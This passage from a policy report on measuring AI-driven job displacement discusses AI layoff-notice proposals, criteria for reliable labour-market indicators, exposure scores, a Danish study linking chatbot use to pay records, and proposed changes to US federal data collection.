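Because these definitions differ, states could report different numbers for identical layoffs. A company that lays off workers after installing a conventional sorting machine would have to report the machine in the three states' layoff notices, but the two broader proposals focus on AI. "Contributed" is also a much easier test to meet than "in substantial part".

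Supporters argue that governments need this information before large numbers of people lose their jobs. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who introduced the California bill, said that without it, government can respond only after workers have lost their livelihoods. Senator Mark Warner expects the federal reports to also show which workers receive retraining and where new opportunities emerge, according to his office's statement *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025).

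Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the California bill. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* calls the bill's requirements "burdensome" and refers to job cuts "allegedly" related to technology. The cost to the state seems modest. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimated that an earlier, broader draft would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. The burden on employers is also fairly small when they already have to file a notice, but regular reports on every unfilled post would take more work.

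The more serious objection is that employers may not know what caused a job loss. A legal duty to report would cover companies that now say nothing, but they still would not know how many people they would have employed without AI, or whether a rival's AI had taken their customers. Penalties for leaving out AI layoffs could reduce under-reporting, but regulators would need a way to show that an employer's stated reason was wrong. Employers do know which posts they left empty and which tasks they gave to software, so their reports on those facts would be more reliable than their opinions about causes.

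## Indicators policymakers can trust

Officials have to decide whether to fund retraining or extend unemployment benefits before economists agree on how many jobs AI has displaced. The most useful indicators for them record what happened to workers and compare groups. Researchers should study the causes separately.

### Five tests for an indicator

A trustworthy indicator has a fixed, published definition, covers a known population and comes with a margin of error. It should also produce similar results when researchers use different reasonable methods, and be available in time for the decision it informs.

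The share of firms using AI shows why a fixed definition matters. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about use in any business function, the reported share rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag. Across all sources, estimates for 2025 range from 9% to 78%. The highest estimate comes from a survey of executives that also covers technologies such as robotics and self-driving vehicles.

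The survey's wording could change again. Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes the Census Bureau as affected by the order. If the questionnaire adopts the term, a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails might change its answer from yes to no.

It can also be hard to know whom an indicator covers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard, updated monthly from ADP payroll records, that tracks employment by age and AI exposure. At launch it covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million classified workers in November 2022. It includes only firms with continuous records over a five-year window, which moves forward every month. A firm that closes or changes payroll provider therefore drops out of the whole series, so the figure for 2023 can differ between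 releases even without any error being found.

A margin of error usually reflects only chance differences in who was sampled. Researchers should therefore repeat their calculations with another exposure score, baseline year or cut-off, and publish both results if they differ.

How soon policymakers need an indicator depends on what they use it for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) for November came out on December 4, about three weeks after the week it describes, which is fast enough for decisions about benefits. The Census Bureau did not publish answers about AI use in 2020–22 from its Annual Business Survey, a large survey of firms, until autumn 2024, which is too slow for almost any decision about AI.

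No current American source passes all five tests. For example, the household survey (CPS) is too small to measure narrow occupations well, and ADP's customers are not typical employers. Policymakers therefore need several indicators with different weaknesses.

Policymakers should not rely on the official ten-year employment projections to measure how AI is affecting jobs now, because the projections describe what would happen under certain assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that they assume technology will progress much as it has in the past, and that the agency adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence.

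### A small set of indicators

| Indicator | Best current US source | Delay | How it can mislead | Reading that would signal displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate by age, with students separate | CPS | 3 weeks | New population estimates each January | The rate for young non-students falls by more than 1 point in a year, while the rate for older workers holds |
| Hires and separations by age and occupation | Quarterly Workforce Indicators (industry only) | 4 to 9 months | The hiring rate recovers once the workforce has shrunk | Hires fall further than separations in exposed work |
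| Occupation shares on constant codes | CPS, checked against OEWS | 3 weeks for CPS, about a year for OEWS | New job titles for the same work | A broad exposed group loses share within most industries |
| Employment gap under several exposure scores and weights | CPS or payroll records, matched to published scores | Same as the employment data | Scores may share the same errors | Every score shows a shortfall larger than its margin of error |
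| AI use and employment for the same firms or workers | None published regularly | Unknown | Adopters differ from other firms | Adopters cut jobs or hiring relative to similar firms, but only after adopting |
| Re-employment and pay after job loss | Displaced Worker Supplement | Up to two years or more | Leaves out people who were never hired | People who lose exposed jobs fare worse than other displaced workers, by a growing margin |

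The employment rate comes first because it also captures young people who have stopped looking for work. The threshold is 1 percentage point because of the survey's size. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 6% of the CPS's roughly 85,000 respondents, about 5,100 answer each month. With an employment rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 1 point for a single month and 0.8 points for the change between two yearly averages. Leaving out students widens the margin slightly. A fall of more than 1 point would show that something is wrong for young people, but not that AI is responsible.

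Hires and separations show how employers are shrinking their workforce. Both are necessary because a steep fall in hiring can accompany an almost equal fall in departures, as in France. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators don't break their data down by occupation. The Stanford dashboard does, but it tracks the number of people employed, not hires.

Occupation shares can show whether the mix of work is changing unusually fast. A common summary adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total:

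change in mix = ½ × sum of (size of each occupation's change in share)

Goldschlag cites work from the Yale Budget Lab that has found no significant change in the distribution of workers across occupations. This is reassuring about mass displacement, but this measure would not reveal losses in one field. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of jobs to 48%, 29% and 23%, the mix has changed by 3 points, the total share lost by the two that shrank. If the economy had 500,000 fewer coding jobs and as many more elsewhere, the mix would change by only about 0.3 points. Officials should therefore also follow a few broad groups of workers exposed to AI, such as all coders.

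Re-employment and pay show how much harm a job loss does. The Displaced Worker Supplement measures both, but it misses people looking for a first job. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, studies that group and ranks college majors by AI exposure. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. An employment count would miss the loss of pay. A slump in technology hiring could also have hurt graduates in exposed majors, so the finding alone does not prove that AI was the cause.

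### Why results should be ranges

A single figure for "exposed workers" conceals the choice of rater and of integration weight (the credit for tasks that need extra software).

BLS has partly dealt with this problem. The exposure categories it released in August 2026 combine three sources that estimate what AI could do with two that record how people use it. BLS first ranks occupations within each source, so that all five are on the same scale. For the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, it takes the median rank across all six versions, which cover human and GPT-4 raters at three weights. It then takes the median rank within each kind of source and uses an algorithm to sort occupations into four categories.

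Taking the median of an occupation's ranks from several sources limits the effect of one odd score, but it hides disagreement. Suppose three sources rank one occupation's exposure to AI above that of 20%, 60% and 95% of other occupations, and rank a second occupation's above 58%, 60% and 62%. Both have a median of 60%, although the sources agree only about the second. Ranks also can't show exposure rising across the whole economy, because they would stay the same if better AI doubled every occupation's score.

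An invented study shows what reporting a range would add. It estimates how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of other young workers, with a margin of error of 3 points for each estimate:

| Ratings used | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −2% | −6% | −5% |
| AI model | +1% | −7% | −6% |

The estimates range from −7% to +1%, and the shortfall is clear only if tasks that need extra software count as exposed. A report that gave only the −7% would make the result seem firm. An official could reasonably watch occupations with those tasks closely while making no claims about occupations where a chatbot alone does the work.

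Researchers who report a range should choose its scores before they see the results, because adding a poor score can make almost any result look uncertain, and leaving out a conflicting one can make a weak result look solid. Agreement among scores is also less reassuring when they share inputs. Of the five sources BLS uses, one is the 2023 ratings, another applies the same rubric with a different AI model, and Anthropic's usage score filters tasks through the same ratings. An error in that rubric could affect three of the five.

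BLS designed its four AI-exposure categories partly for students choosing a career, and they may be detailed enough for that purpose, but estimates of job losses need more detail. *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* says that California's Employment Development Department is working to combine state employment data with measures like these. The department's results would be more useful if it also published them by separate score.

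### AI use and pay records in Denmark

Exposure scores indicate only where AI might matter. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead ask who uses AI and link the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation.

Researchers working with Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The 2024 survey covered 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, accountants and teachers. Respondents reported whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged this, provided a chatbot or offered training. Danish tax authorities record every employee's earnings and hours each month, so the researchers could follow the same people and workplaces from before ChatGPT's release until December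 2024.

They compare how outcomes changed for adopters and for others in the same occupation, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change for adopters − change for non-adopters

Comparing pay growth rather than pay levels matters because chatbot users were already better paid. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not. If users' pay rose from 109 to 113.4 while the others' rose from 100 to 104, users would still earn 9% more, but both groups' pay would have grown by 4%, so the estimated effect would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard find much the same in the real data, where the whole pay gap predates ChatGPT. They can rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, and they find no significant effect even among daily users.

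They also find no difference in total hours worked between workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't, again ruling out effects above 2%. For young workers, the comparison is especially useful. The share of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8%. At workplaces that encourage chatbots, the share could have fallen by at most a third of a point more than elsewhere. About 43% of workplaces encourage them, so the most that this difference could explain is:

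0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

That is less than a quarter of the decline.

In the Danish data, young people in exposed occupations fell behind about as much at workplaces that didn't encourage AI use as at those that did. An exposure score could not have shown this, because it is the same for every software developer, wherever they work. A study based on such scores would have found only that young people in these occupations fell behind, and might have attributed this to AI.

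The study also suggests why AI can spread without changing employment. Among chatbot users, 85% say they spend some of the time saved on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into better-paid work.

### When adopting firms differ

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and employment at the ones that do may have been changing at a different rate anyway. Suppose adopters would have grown by 3% without AI while other firms stayed the same size. If AI then cut adopters' employment by about 3%, neither group would grow and the estimated effect would be zero, even though AI had displaced people.

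Humlum and Vestergaard find that firms that encourage chatbot use are slightly younger, more productive and more often privately owned. But firm characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, and adopting and non-adopting workplaces followed similar trends before ChatGPT. These findings make a large hidden difference between the workplaces less likely, but they can't rule out one that began later.

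The comparison also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share equally, which economists call the "missing intercept". A firm that has not adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers. If employment falls by 3% in both groups, the estimated effect is again zero.

Humlum and Vestergaard offer reasons to think such effects are small. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of workers who don't use chatbots say AI has not affected their pay. The stable share is good evidence against large losses across all ages. It is weaker evidence about young people, whose numbers did fall, and the survey could not include people who had never been hired.

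The two groups also differ less in AI use than their labels suggest. At workplaces with no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work at least once, so the study compares workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less. Every worker surveyed still had a job in one of the exposed occupations in mid-2024, so the sample could not include workplaces that had already eliminated all such jobs.

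Even so, the study is strong evidence that Danish employers who adopted chatbots had not cut jobs more than other employers by the end of 2024. It doesn't cover newer AI systems or rule out job losses outside the firms that adopted chatbots.

### Proposals to fill the gaps

The United States already has many of the things a similar study would need. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, proposes linking the Census Bureau's surveys of firms' AI use to its wage records. The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million firms over twelve weeks, and 10% to 15% respond, so it could cover 120,000 to 180,000 firms in that time. Many firms that don't respond still file wage records, so the bureau could also check whether their employment trends differ from those of firms that do.

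| Proposal | Supporters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Link AI surveys to wage records | Goldschlag | Not linked as of August 2026 |
| Add occupations to wage records | Goldschlag, Foundation for American Innovation | Some states have started |
| Add occupation or AI questions to JOLTS | Nine senators; Goldschlag for AI questions only | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| Add questions on AI use to the CPS | Nine senators, Goldschlag, Foundation for American Innovation | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
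| Update the SOC more often | Observers cited by CRS | Next version still due in 2028 |

Adding occupations to unemployment insurance wage records would fill the largest gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) favours this approach because it would add only a few fields to reports that employers already file. Washington State already requires an occupation code. The federal government has little direct control over what states collect, but it could pass a law, pay for new systems or publish a common standard. A House committee draft for fiscal year 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop such a standard.

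As an alternative, Goldschlag suggests matching occupations from income tax returns to the wage records. Employers would not have to report anything new. However, workers enter an occupation on their tax returns only once a year, so the matched records would not show when someone changed occupation. Goldschlag also proposes adding the National Directory of New Hires, which would make hiring figures more timely because employers must report to it within 20 days of hiring someone.

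Nine senators, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, asked for changes to three surveys in a letter that PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI’s Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026) reported in March. They suggested that JOLTS, the survey of job openings and turnover, collect the occupations and pay of workers who are hired or leave, and count hires and layoffs related to AI.

Both think tanks oppose adding occupations to JOLTS. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month. If they were spread evenly over 800 occupations, each occupation would have about nine businesses. Goldschlag would add only questions about whether firms use AI and perhaps how many hires and separations resulted from it. The question about AI use is better, since firms often can't tell why their staffing changed.

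The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three monthly questions to the CPS: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Researchers could then compare later employment among users and non-users, because the CPS follows the same households over time. But this comparison could understate the harm AI does to employment. A support agent whose employer replaces her with a chatbot may never have used AI herself, so her job loss would be counted among non-users. Some workers also use software with built-in AI without realising it.

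The senators' third choice, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, follows the same people for decades. A new group will begin in 2027, and designers are already writing the questionnaire, so a delay could lose information about the start of the members' careers.

More frequent updates to the official list of occupations (SOC) would help statistics capture new jobs. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that existing data do not adequately capture work emerging from new technologies. But every revision risks making earlier and later data hard to compare. Agencies could reduce this problem by classifying the same sample of jobs under both the old and new lists, which would show how much of a measured change comes from the new classification.

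### What agencies have adopted

By late 2026, agencies had done more to measure AI use and exposure than to connect them with employment. The BLS had exposure categories, and the Census Bureau asked firms a longer set of AI questions in late 2025 and early 2026. The bureau has also published data on how much time AI saves workers, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* None of these shows whether the same workers or firms gained or lost jobs.

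Congress told BLS, in a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, to track AI's effects, including "job loss, creation, and displacement". The Labor Department has announced plans for an AI Workforce Research Hub with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The hub would publish regular analysis. Beech, who writes for Equitable Growth, also lists the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, two bipartisan bills that would require new federal data. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

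### Costs, and the case for repairs first

New survey questions take respondents' time, and some may stop answering. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that detailed occupation questions in JOLTS could lower its response rate. Wage records avoid this risk because the law requires employers to file them, but employers would still have to match their job titles to official codes. Language models could help with the matching, though they might also repeat the same mistake across thousands of firms.

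There is a good argument for repairing existing surveys before adding to them. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) reports that the CPS faces higher labour and travel costs and needs more contacts to reach its target sample. A modernisation project that began in 2023 is meant to keep the survey sustainable. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are undermining BLS's ability to produce reliable data. Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* reports that BLS is also investigating improvements to the employer survey. If these surveys deteriorate, new AI questions will be of little use, because researchers will lack good employment figures to compare the answers with.

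Repairing the Current Population Survey (CPS) would not be enough to track small occupations. Restoring its response rate to the 2015 level would shrink the monthly margin of error for young software developers only from 27% to about 24%. Reducing the margin to 5% would take about 1,080 respondents instead of 36, which means a survey 30 times as large, covering 1.8 million households. Only administrative records can cover that many people at a reasonable cost.

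These considerations suggest protecting the CPS and the employer survey first, because most other indicators depend on them. Linking the Census Bureau's AI surveys to its wage records should come next, since it needs staff and legal approval but no new data from firms. Adding occupations to wage records would take longer and cost employers more, but it would provide the most new information about jobs. The three CPS questions are cheap enough to test in the meantime. Adding occupation questions to JOLTS would probably cost more than the information is worth.

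If states start collecting occupation data now with systems built around the 2018 codes, they will have to convert those systems when the new list arrives in 2028, just as their first few years of data become useful. A national standard should therefore require employers to report the job title as well as the code, so that statisticians can reclassify the same jobs under the new list.
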